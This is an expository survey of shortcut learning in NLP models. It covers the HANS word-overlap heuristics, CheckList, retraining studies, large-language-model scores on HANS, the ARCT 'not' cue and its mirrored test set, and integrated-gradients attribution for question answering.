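Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, suggest investigating why a model fails a challenge set by training it a little further on a few examples from that set. If its score recovers and its ordinary accuracy holds, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If nothing changes, the model itself may be unable to handle them. ESIM needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap on the word-overlap and negation tests. On misspellings, further training barely helped. On numbers, it closed the whole gap but reduced accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI. The model had probably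 learned new shortcuts, since 100 sentence pairs are too few to teach arithmetic and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules score above 80% on the number test.

Recovery on the other tests may be just as narrow. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple neural network on data that included the phrase "and false is not true". Its score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its ordinary accuracy. But it scored 49.0% when the added statement was "green is not red", because it had learned to disregard only the phrase used in retraining.

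### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this kind of testing into a general method called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. Their examples come from sentiment analysis, in which a model judges whether a text is positive or negative:

- A minimum functionality test consists of simple examples with known answers. A template for negated praise produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food." Google's commercial sentiment model failed on 76.4% of them.
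- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. Replacing one place name with another in tweets about airlines changed the Google model's prediction in 20.8% of cases.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, if at all. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but the Google model's score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's.

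In these terms, the three tests with added statements are invariance tests, and the antonym and number tests are minimum functionality tests. If a model fails an invariance test, the edit caused the output to change, since nothing else differed, but failing a minimum functionality test doesn't identify the cause. Invariance and directional tests also work on unlabeled text, because the tester only compares two outputs.

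In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it, but a tester still has to think of each test.

### The three rules in HANS

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) uses minimum functionality tests to check whether a model answers "entailment" when the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) split this suspected shortcut into three rules. For each rule, the table gives an example on which it fails and the number of MultiNLI training pairs it gets right and wrong.

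| Rule: a premise entails ... | Premise | Hypothesis, not entailed | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent: any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

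The rules are nested because every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap. The counts in the first row therefore include those in the other two.

The lexical overlap rule applies to 2,419 pairs in the MultiNLI training set and is right for 89% of them. The 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those pairs by learning a separate rule about negation and keeping the overlap rule for everything else. The 2,419 pairs are also only 0.6% of the training set, so a model can do very well on MultiNLI however it handles them.

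For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. One subsequence template produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran".

Templates produce dull sentences, but they make it easier to rule out other explanations for an error. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, because a model could reject an implausible hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. Some pairs require a model to know that a verb can take a whole clause, as in "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer." For those pairs, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each construction needed. They also kept the examples of each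 rule separate, so no pair in the lexical overlap set is an example of the subsequence rule.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in pairs like "The actor was helped by the judge" and "The actor helped the judge". The actor may also have helped the judge, which would make the pair neutral, but a reader would normally assume the actor did not, which would make it a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues counted both contradiction and neutral answers as non-entailment, which raises the chance score from a third to a half. Two other ways of merging the labels, including merging them before training, gave similar results.

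They trained four models on MultiNLI: DA, ESIM, SPINN and BERT. Gururangan and colleagues had tested DA and ESIM on Easy and Hard pairs. SPINN also receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. Accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 67.0% for SPINN to 84.1% for BERT. All four models were nearly perfect on the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer. Where the rules give the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in at least 50 of the 60 combinations of model and template. BERT got 39% of the pairs right for one type of conjunction ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor"), but 0% of the pairs that swap subject and object.

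### What the scores prove

McCoy and colleagues' main finding is only that the models behave as one would expect if they had adopted the rules. The same scores could have several other explanations.

Difficulty alone can't explain the models' errors on HANS, which fall almost entirely on non-entailed pairs. People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers who passed a set of control questions scored 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study. But they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), and three linguists scored 97% overall.

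Another possibility is that the models answer "entailment" to any short sentence about doctors and lawyers. HANS can't exclude this by itself, because the correct label varies across its pairs but the premise always contains all the words of the hypothesis. Showing that overlap is responsible would also require pairs with the same meaning but fewer shared words, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The attorney called on the physician." If a model answered "entailment" for "The lawyer visited the doctor" but not for this version, the shared words would be the likely cause. Tests by Naik and colleagues on other models provide some evidence of this kind, since less overlap led to fewer "entailment" answers.

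DA's architecture is better evidence than its scores. DA receives no information about word order, so its input for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" is the same as for the first sentence paired with itself. Since a sentence always entails itself, DA can't learn to reject the swapped pair without also rejecting pairs of identical sentences.

DA and BERT both scored 0% on these pairs, but for different reasons. Unlike DA, BERT receives word order, and separate tests had shown that it handles subject-verb agreement well. It therefore probably had the information it needed to reject the swap but did not use it.

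BERT's uneven scores also count against the idea that it followed a single, strict overlap rule, which would have produced a score of 0% on every non-entailed template. BERT scored about 50% on clauses introduced by words like "if" and "unless", where "Unless the senators ran" does not entail that they ran. It accepted every pair in which "because" or a similar word introduced the clause, so it distinguished the two kinds of word about half the time. However, it scored 0% on the main clauses of sentences with "if" or "unless". For example, "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" does not entail that the doctors resigned.

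BERT's 39% accuracy on the non-entailed conjunctions may also reflect partial understanding, but the evidence is weaker because BERT got 23% of the entailed conjunctions wrong, even though the overlap rule would have given the right answer. Part of its success on the non-entailed pairs may come from a general tendency to answer "non-entailment" when a sentence contains "and".

High overlap probably biases BERT strongly toward "entailment", and some constructions partly counteract that bias. The evidence as a whole supports this claim, which is weaker than saying that BERT has adopted the overlap rule. HANS doesn't show what happens inside the model to produce the bias.

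### One hundred copies of BERT

The HANS paper reports one set of scores for BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times to find out how much such scores depend on chance. All copies started from the same pre-trained network and saw the same training pairs, differing only in the order of those pairs and in the random starting values of the small output layer.

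On ordinary MultiNLI pairs, the copies were almost interchangeable. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. On the five non-entailed templates for lexical overlap, they differed enormously:

| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis, not entailed | HANS paper | Mean of 100 copies | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 0–66% |
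| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% | 41% | 4–76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% | 33% | 9–67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% | 45% | 12–72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 0–4% |

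The well-known figure of 0% on swaps therefore comes from one copy of BERT. The average copy got about a fifth of them right, and the best got two thirds. Anyone who compares two training methods on HANS using one run of each may be measuring random variation between runs.

The experiment also gives unusually clear evidence that a shortcut is a property of the trained model, whereas an artifact is a property of the data. All 100 copies were trained on the same data, so the data cannot explain why one copy rejected most swaps and another rejected none. A developer also could not have used MultiNLI scores to pick the better copy.

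McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that small accidents determine which one results. Later evidence supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that copies that do well on lexical overlap lie in a separate "basin" from those that fail. Gradually changing one copy's parameters into another's causes no large rise in error if both copies are in the same basin, but it does if they are in different basins. This links the difference in behavior to a difference in parameters, though it doesn't identify the process that makes some copies reject swaps.

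Luck can't account for all the failures, because every copy did badly on some kinds of pair. No copy got more than 4% of the passives right, and none exceeded 14% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs as a whole.

### Changing the training data

If BERT relies on overlap because MultiNLI contains too few exceptions, adding exceptions should fix it. McCoy and colleagues tested this in the HANS paper by adding 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MultiNLI. The added pairs included none of the test pairs. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except for DA on pairs that depend on word order.

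Models trained on HANS examples might only have memorized the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also trained models on 24 of the 30 templates and tested them on the other six. The results were mixed. BERT learned to reject kinds of swap that were not in its training data and to treat "probably" differently from "certainly". But when trained without the templates for clauses that follow "unless" or "because", it seems to have replaced one bad rule with another, apparently answering "non-entailment" for both. It correctly rejected all the "unless" pairs, up from about half, but accepted only 3% of the "because" pairs, which it had previously got right.

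In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used a smaller change to the training data to distinguish between two explanations of BERT's failure. If pre-training never gave BERT the necessary knowledge of grammar, it would have to learn each construction separately, from many examples. If BERT has that knowledge but MultiNLI has too few examples that teach BERT to apply it, a few examples of one construction should also improve its performance on others.

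The extra training pairs were made by swapping subject and object in sentences from MultiNLI. For example, the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was paired with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled non-entailment. Some labels were wrong, since "the buyer met the seller" does entail "the seller met the buyer", but accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. The table compares BERT trained with and without 1,215 of these pairs. The third column, based on the sample sentences in the paper, shows whether the words of the hypothesis appear in the same order as in the premise.

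| Construction | Correct answer | Same word order | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Non-entailment | No | 19% | 100% |
| Preposition | Non-entailment | No | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clause | Non-entailment | No | 33% | 83% |
| Conjunction | Non-entailment | No | 45% | 81% |
| Passive | Non-entailment | Yes | 1% | 13% |
| Preposition | Entailment | Yes | 100% | 86% |
| Relative clause, main statement | Entailment | Yes | 99% | 89% |
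| Conjunction | Entailment | Yes | 83% | 66% |
| Relative clause, statement inside it | Entailment | No | 98% | 76% |
| Passive | Entailment | No | 100% | 67% |

Accuracy on relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, although the extra pairs were made only by swapping subjects and objects. As a control, Min and colleagues added pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels, which made no significant difference. They conclude that BERT had already learned much of the grammar and needed only a little extra training to use it. They think passives are an exception, and that BERT may lack the knowledge to handle them.

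The extra pairs could also have taught BERT a new shortcut, which is to answer "non-entailment" when the hypothesis has the same words as the premise in a different order. This shortcut would produce large gains on the first four rows and little gain on non-entailed passives, where the order doesn't change. It would also produce losses on the last two rows, where the order changes but the premise still entails the hypothesis, and those rows do show the largest losses in the table. On passives, the extra training arguably made BERT worse, because it now rejected 33% of the true ones and only 13% of the false ones.

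The new rule can't fully explain BERT's behavior, since the model still accepted two thirds of the entailed passives. But it would explain why BERT improved so little on the other parts of HANS, where the words always keep their order. Accuracy rose only from 5% to 23% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs and from 13% to 18% on the constituent pairs. A good further test would use new pairs in which word order and the correct label vary independently.

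In both retraining studies, changing the training data changed the error, so the makeup of that data is one cause of it. The original scores could not establish this. Neither study identifies which of the existing MultiNLI pairs are responsible. Researchers have approached that question with influence functions, a form of training-example attribution.

### Large language models on HANS

BERT trained in the ordinary way still fails. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an accuracy of 9.5% (±9.8 points) on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. In ten runs reported in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), BERT answered "entailment" to about 95% of all HANS pairs and scored 52% overall. Min, Yang and Wein, who wrote that paper, note that training for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the usual three, improves performance considerably.

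The same paper tests GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using a prompt and no fine-tuning. It scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI. Adding five worked examples to the prompt did not change the HANS score. The paper cites a score of 75% for the older GPT-3.5.

A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% on HANS, so 82% is a large improvement. The overall score doesn't show how many of the errors are wrong "yes" (entailment) answers, but another result in the paper allows a rough estimate. When Min and colleagues added a formal outline of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o answered "no" 1,759 more times and its accuracy rose to 87%, a gain of about 1,500 correct answers. Most of the new "no" answers must therefore have replaced a wrong "yes".

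By this arithmetic, GPT-4o wrongly accepted at least 10% of the 15,000 non-entailed hypotheses, and about 36% if all its errors were of this kind. The 100 copies of BERT wrongly accepted about 85% on average. GPT-4o therefore still made the error that HANS targets, but much less often. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may make it less often still.

The outlines don't seem to have improved the model's reasoning. They reduced its accuracy on MultiNLI from 91% to 75%, and Min and colleagues conclude that the outlines exaggerate small differences in wording. This exaggeration pushes the model toward "no" on both datasets, which happens to help on HANS.

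Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested open models from two families, Llama 3.1 (three sizes, up to 405 billion parameters) and Mistral (three models), all without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The models did poorly on HANS with no examples in the prompt and much better with even one. An example teaches the answer format as well as the task, so the poor scores without examples may be weak evidence that the models rely on word overlap. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Madaan and colleagues also searched the training data of two similar models for passages from HANS and found almost none, which makes it unlikely that memorized test pairs explain the better scores.

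*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model with about a billion parameters. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, help connect "banker" with "saw" in phrases like "the banker who the tourists saw". Amplifying such heads by half raised the score to 54.9%. The direction fits the idea that the model underuses grammar, but the gain is small. An overall score near 50% could also come from random answers, so it isn't evidence of an overlap rule.

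Fine-tuning may bring the problem back in larger models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) tests a new training method by fine-tuning LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI. The method improves their HANS scores mainly on non-entailed pairs, which suggests that models fine-tuned the ordinary way wrongly label many of these pairs "entailment".

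Evidence from other datasets is harder to interpret. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models, including Qwen2.5-72B, tend to score higher on figurative sentence pairs with more shared words. But the datasets it compares differ in other ways, and sentences that share words may be easier to compare.

New datasets still contain the cue. When Chomphooyod and colleagues checked SEA-NLI for bias, they tested a rule that predicts the label from the amount of overlap alone. It predicts entailment when overlap is high, contradiction when it is moderate, and neutral when it is low. Its weighted F1 score was 57% on the unfiltered pairs, 54% on the normal version of the finished dataset and 40% on the hard version. A model fine-tuned on the unfiltered pairs could reduce its training error by relying on overlap, just as BERT could on MultiNLI.

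## Choosing warrants by their wording: the argument comprehension task

In 2019, after fine-tuning on only 1,210 questions, BERT came within three points of average human accuracy on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), a test of reasoning about everyday arguments. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues introduced the test in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017).

Each ARCT question consists of a claim, a reason someone gave for it, and two further statements. One of these, the warrant, links the reason to the claim. The other, the alternative warrant, would make the same reason support the opposite claim. The model has to pick the warrant. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give this example:

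| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Reason | "People can choose not to use Google" |
| Claim | "Google is not a harmful monopoly" |
| Warrant (correct) | "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" |
| Alternative warrant (wrong) | "All other search engines redirect to Google" |

As The Gradient points out, "redirect to" is an odd phrase here, but it seems to mean that the other search engines show Google's results. If they did, people who tried to avoid Google would still end up using it, so their freedom to choose would not defend the company. To reason its way to the answer, a model needs to know that Google is a search engine and how consumer choice relates to monopoly.

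The reasons come from reader comments on *New York Times* debates. Habernal and colleagues wrote two opposing claims for each debate, and crowd workers decided which claim each comment supported. Workers were then shown a reason with the claim its author opposed, and wrote an alternative warrant to connect the two. To get the warrant, workers changed the alternative as little as possible so that it supported the author's side. One commenter wanted to ban declawing because cats need their claws for defense. The alternative warrant was "most house cats don't face enemies", which became "most house cats face enemies".

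This produced 1,970 questions, of which 444, all from debates in 2017, form the test set. A group of 173 people answered ten questions each and averaged 79.8%. That group included people with extensive training in logic or argumentation, who averaged 90.9%, although Niven and Kao call 79.8% the score of untrained people.

Computers did much worse at first. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018) describes a competition among 21 systems. The best scored 71.2%, and many hardly beat the 50% expected from guessing. Niven and Kao then fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 20 times with different random seeds. The median run scored 71.2% and the best 77.0%. These scores made the researchers suspicious, because nothing in the training had supplied the world knowledge the questions seem to require.

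### How much "not" gives away

Niven and Kao looked for words that reveal the correct warrant. They define three quantities for a word *k* in a set of *n* questions:

- Applicability, $\alpha_k$, is the number of questions in which the word appears in one warrant and not in the other.
- Productivity, $\pi_k$, is the share of those questions in which the warrant with the word is correct.
- Coverage, $\xi_k = \alpha_k / n$, is the share of all questions in which the word appears in only one warrant.

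A word with a productivity above 50% is a useful cue, and its coverage shows how often a model could use it. The strongest single word was "not". Suppose a model picks the warrant with "not" whenever only one has it, and guesses otherwise. Its expected accuracy is

$$\xi_k \pi_k + \frac{1 - \xi_k}{2}$$

For the whole dataset, this gives 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. The last column of the table shows the result of the same formula for each part of the data.

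| Questions | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 59.9% |
| Development | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55.3% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57.0% |

The cue probably comes from how workers wrote the warrants. According to *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues, 2020), workers typically inserted "not" to turn one warrant into the other. They wrote the correct warrant second, so it would contain "not" more often, as Niven and Kao found.

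The rule beats guessing by ten points on the training questions, so learning it would improve a model's training accuracy. On the test questions it beats guessing by only a point and a half, so it can't explain a score of 77%. Niven and Kao say that "not" is one of many cues, and mention "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot". They also found that BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler models did in the questions that were easy for it. They did not directly test whether BERT's choice depends on the word, for example by rephrasing a warrant to remove "not" while keeping its meaning.

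A cue can work on one set of debates and fail on the next. Habernal and colleagues had earlier tried a rule that ignored the claim and the reason, and chose whichever warrant a simple language model scored as *less* likely. They thought the correct warrant might read slightly worse because it was a rewritten sentence. The rule scored 61.7% on the 2016 development questions and exactly 50% on the test questions.

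### Adding up the partial scores

To measure all the cues together, Niven and Kao trained BERT on only parts of each question, much as others had trained hypothesis-only baselines for NLI. The table shows percent accuracy on the test set.

| Input | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Warrants only | 65.6 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
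| Claim and warrants | 53.2 | 50.3 | 73.2 |

Using the last column, they calculate that warrants alone give 71%, the reason adds four points and the claim adds two, for a total of 77%. They conclude that cues account for BERT's entire score. The sum is exact when counted in questions. Warrants alone give 316 correct answers, the reason adds 17 and the claim adds 9, for a total of 342, the number that the best full model got right.

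The match is a coincidence and holds only for the best runs. Adding the reason lowers the median score by 10.1 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17.2, so the same sum predicts a median of 40.2% for the full model. The actual median was 71.2%. For the means, the sum predicts 47.6%, and the actual score was 67.1%.

The medians aren't a fair measure of the cues either. Extra input can't remove information from the warrants, so the lower scores probably mean that more runs failed to train. BERT can fail to train on small datasets, and it did in five of the 20 runs with the full input. There is also no reason to expect the gains of separately trained models to add up, whichever column one uses.

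Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the full model and the partial models get the same questions right, or that they do so for the same reasons. Niven and Kao published their models' answers to every question, so anyone could count how many questions the models both get right.

Some of the cues a partial-input model uses are also probably not "spurious". Habernal and colleagues kept only reasons from which workers could tell which side the commenter was on. Someone who reads "People can choose not to use Google" can therefore guess the missing claim and pick the warrant that fits it. Given only the warrants, a model might choose the one that is true, since most search engines don't send their users to Google. Choosing that way would still bypass the task, but it requires more than counting words.

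Some evidence suggests that BERT used more than single words. On the warrants alone, BERT scored 71.2%, while a model given the meanings of the words but not their order scored at most 60.6%. The difference could come from combinations of words or from some sense of which statement is plausible, and these scores don't show which.

### The mirrored test set

The alternative warrant in an ARCT question supports the opposite claim, so negating the claim creates a second question with the opposite answer. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the reason stays the same, the correct warrant is "All other search engines redirect to Google." Niven and Kao added a negated copy of every question to the development and test sets, which doubled the test set to 888 questions. They call the new sets "adversarial", though The Gradient objects that this word usually describes inputs that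 mislead a model. "Mirrored" is a better name, since each pair of warrants now appears twice with opposite answers.

A model that ignores the claim must score 50% on this set. Niven and Kao's models give each warrant a score and choose the higher one. Without the claim, the two versions of a question are identical, so the model chooses the same warrant both times and is right exactly once. This holds for any cue in the reason or the warrants. Most challenge sets require the tester to guess the cue, but here the tester only has to guess which part of the input the model ignores.

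As expected, BERT models trained without the claim never scored above 50.2%. More importantly, BERT with the full input averaged 50.4% and reached 53.3% in its best run. After fixing a bug in their random seeds, Niven and Kao repeated the experiment and got an average of 50.9%.

This is much stronger evidence than the sum of partial scores because it comes from models that received the whole question, and the mean, median and best run all support the same conclusion. A score near 50% means that having the claim didn't help BERT choose. BERT may have ignored the claim, or it may have changed its choice when the claim changed but been wrong as often as right.

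Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension." This is close to right for what BERT learned from this dataset, but needs some qualification.

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original questions, where a model can do well without the claim. (The first version of their paper got this wrong, and they later corrected it.) The result therefore doesn't show what BERT could learn from better data. They mention that training on mirrored questions leads to scores above chance, which they attribute to cues that combine the claim with the warrants. Habernal and colleagues had already tried adding opposite claims to the training data, and their simpler networks then did no better than guessing.

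The models tested on the mirrored set may also differ from the one that scored 77%, because Niven and Kao chose which stage of training to keep using mirrored development questions. Testing the 77% model on the mirrored set would have been more direct. If it still got 77% of the original questions right, an overall score of 50.4% would imply about 24% on the negated ones.

The mirrored set can't distinguish a model that counts words from one that understands the reason, infers the usual claim from it and ignores the stated claim. Both score 50%. The high score from warrants alone makes it unlikely that the second strategy explains most of BERT's success, but the test can't prove that BERT learned "nothing". It does show that fine-tuning on the original questions failed to teach BERT to match a warrant to the stated claim, which is the skill ARCT was supposed to measure.

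### Later scores on the mirrored set

Rodrigues and colleagues reran six systems from the 2018 competition. The winner, GIST, fell from 71.4% on the original questions to 50.0% on the mirrored set. The six scores on the mirrored set ranged from 46.6% to 55.5%, and the highest came from NLITrans, an earlier system by Niven and Kao that first learns from MultiNLI. Only two of the six scores are below 50%, although Rodrigues and colleagues describe the results as lower than random guessing.

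Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, avoided the training cues by not fine-tuning. For each warrant, they joined the reason, warrant and claim into one passage, then chose the passage whose words had the higher average probability under the model. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, fine-tuned newer models. They also appear to have used mirrored training questions, since their training set is twice the original size and "not" no longer predicts the correct warrant in their data.

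| Model | Fine-tuning | Mirrored set | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Original ARCT questions | 50.4% | Niven and Kao |
| BERT-large | None | 51.7% | Zhou and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large | None | 59.9% | Zhou and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large | CommonsenseQA, a different test | 62.7% | Branco and colleagues |
| GPT-2 medium | Mirrored ARCT questions | 54.0% | Branco and colleagues |
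| T5-large | Mirrored ARCT questions | 74.3% | Branco and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large | Mirrored ARCT questions | 81.5% | Branco and colleagues |

RoBERTa's 81.5% can't come from the warrants alone. Even if a model gets at least one version of every question right, it must get both versions right in 63% of the pairs to reach that score, which means changing its choice when the claim changes. The closest published comparison, 90.9% for people, comes from the original questions. People might find the negated questions harder, because these combine each reason with the claim it seems to oppose.

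Branco and colleagues nevertheless suspect a shortcut, because RoBERTa hardly needed the reason. In their partial-input tests, it scored 83.1% with the full input, 78.5% with only the claim and warrants, and 50% with only the reason and warrants. Mirroring makes the claim necessary, but not the reason.

One cue that survives mirroring is a match between the claim and the warrant. An example is the rule "choose the warrant with 'not' if the claim has 'not', and the other one if it doesn't." This rule gets both versions of the Google example right, if "don't" counts as "do not". It gets both versions of another ARCT question wrong. In that question, the claim is "Marijuana is not a gateway drug", the reason is that milk isn't one either, and the correct warrant is "milk is similar to marijuana" rather than "milk is not marijuana". Because negating the claim reverses the rule's choice, the rule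 is right twice or wrong twice on such pairs, so its score could be far from 50%.

Branco and colleagues searched for cues by calculating each word's productivity, and found none above 50%. Productivity is calculated from the warrants alone, and in a fully mirrored dataset it is 50% for every word by construction, so the search couldn't have detected a cue of the matching kind.

A high score without the reason can also come from background knowledge. Someone who knows only that the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly" can sensibly choose "All other search engines redirect to Google." RoBERTa scored 62.7% after training on CommonsenseQA and 59.9% with no fine-tuning. Both results suggest that the model has some knowledge of this sort, because in neither case had it seen ARCT training questions from which to learn their particular cues. It is unclear how much of the further rise to 81.5%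 reflects better use of that knowledge and how much reflects new cues.

In another behavioral test, Branco and colleagues used a program to find near-synonym substitutions that change the model's answer. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.6%, so the model is sensitive to wording that should matter little. But the drop doesn't measure how often RoBERTa uses a shortcut on ordinary questions, because the program searches for the worst case and some substitutions may alter the meaning.

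A second kind of mirroring could test whether a model uses the reason. If the reason in the marijuana question were "Milk is a gateway drug", the correct warrant for the same claim would be the other one, "milk is not marijuana". Any model that ignores the reason would score 50% on a test set containing both versions, even if it matches claims to warrants.

Scores for recent large language models on the mirrored set are hard to find, although researchers still use ARCT. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) uses it to test a system that combines a language model with formal logic. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 46 argumentation tasks for models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. The paper cites the original dataset and lists the input as a claim and two warrants, without the reason. If the prompts also omit the reason,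 a model could score well by choosing the warrant that sounds true or best suits the claim.

Memorization could also inflate the scores of such models, because the questions have been public for years and may be in their pre-training data. Branco and colleagues found no overlap between the ARCT test questions and the pre-training text they searched in 2021, but each newer model would need its own check.

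## Attribution used to write test questions: question answering

In most of the tests so far, the researchers had to suspect a cue before they could test for it. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues used feature attribution to find possible cues. They scored the words of each question, looked for important words with low scores and trivial words with high ones, and then edited the questions to check what they had found. They tested three systems, which answered questions about images, tables and passages of text.

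### Integrated gradients

The scores came from integrated gradients, a method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). A simpler method would use the gradient alone, but the gradient can be zero for an input that matters. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is 0, but setting the input to 0 would lower the output to 0.

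Integrated gradients avoids this problem by measuring the gradient at many points:

1. Choose a baseline, an input that carries no information. Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question and left the image, table or passage as it was.
2. Draw a straight line from the baseline to the real input. Networks represent each word as a list of numbers, so they can process a point 30% of the way from a blank to "bricks", although no such word exists.
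3. Calculate the gradient at points along the line and take the average. Between 20 and 300 points are usually enough.
4. Multiply each input's average gradient by the difference between its real value and its baseline value.

As a formula, the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the baseline, $F$ is the output (such as the probability of one answer) and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the line covered. A word's score is the total for the numbers that represent it. The scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

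One example is a small network that outputs $x_1 - x_2 - 1$, or 0 if that is negative. It outputs 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0).

| Part of the line | Output | Gradient for $x_1$ | Gradient for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) | Stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) to (3, 1) | Rises from 0 to 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first input changed by 3, so its score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The second changed by 1, so its score is −0.5. The scores add up to 1, the change in the output.

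An input can get a score of zero and still affect the output. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the input is (1, 3). The first input is smaller all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so it gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. But setting the second input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This example contradicts Mudrakarta and colleagues' claim that influential inputs always get a nonzero score. A related method gives each input 0.5, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. A low score for an important word is therefore only a reason to suspect that the model ignores it.

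### Words the image system ignored

The image system chose among the 3,000 most common answers in its training data. It got 61.1% right on VQA 1.0, a dataset of crowdsourced questions about photos. It correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words in the question, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. The answer was still "very" when Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and when they asked "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building". Their conference slides also show that replacing "symmetrical" with "asymmetrical", which should reverse the answer, did not change it.

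Across the dataset, words like "what", "how", "there" and "doing" often scored highest, while nouns often scored very low. To test whether the system ignored the subject of a question, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject with one of ten nouns that consistently scored low, producing questions like "What is the tweet doing?" The system gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right. But it had no way to reject a senseless question, so repeating the most likely answer may have been a reasonable guess. Asking about a different object in the same photo would be a stricter test, because the new question would have its own correct answer.

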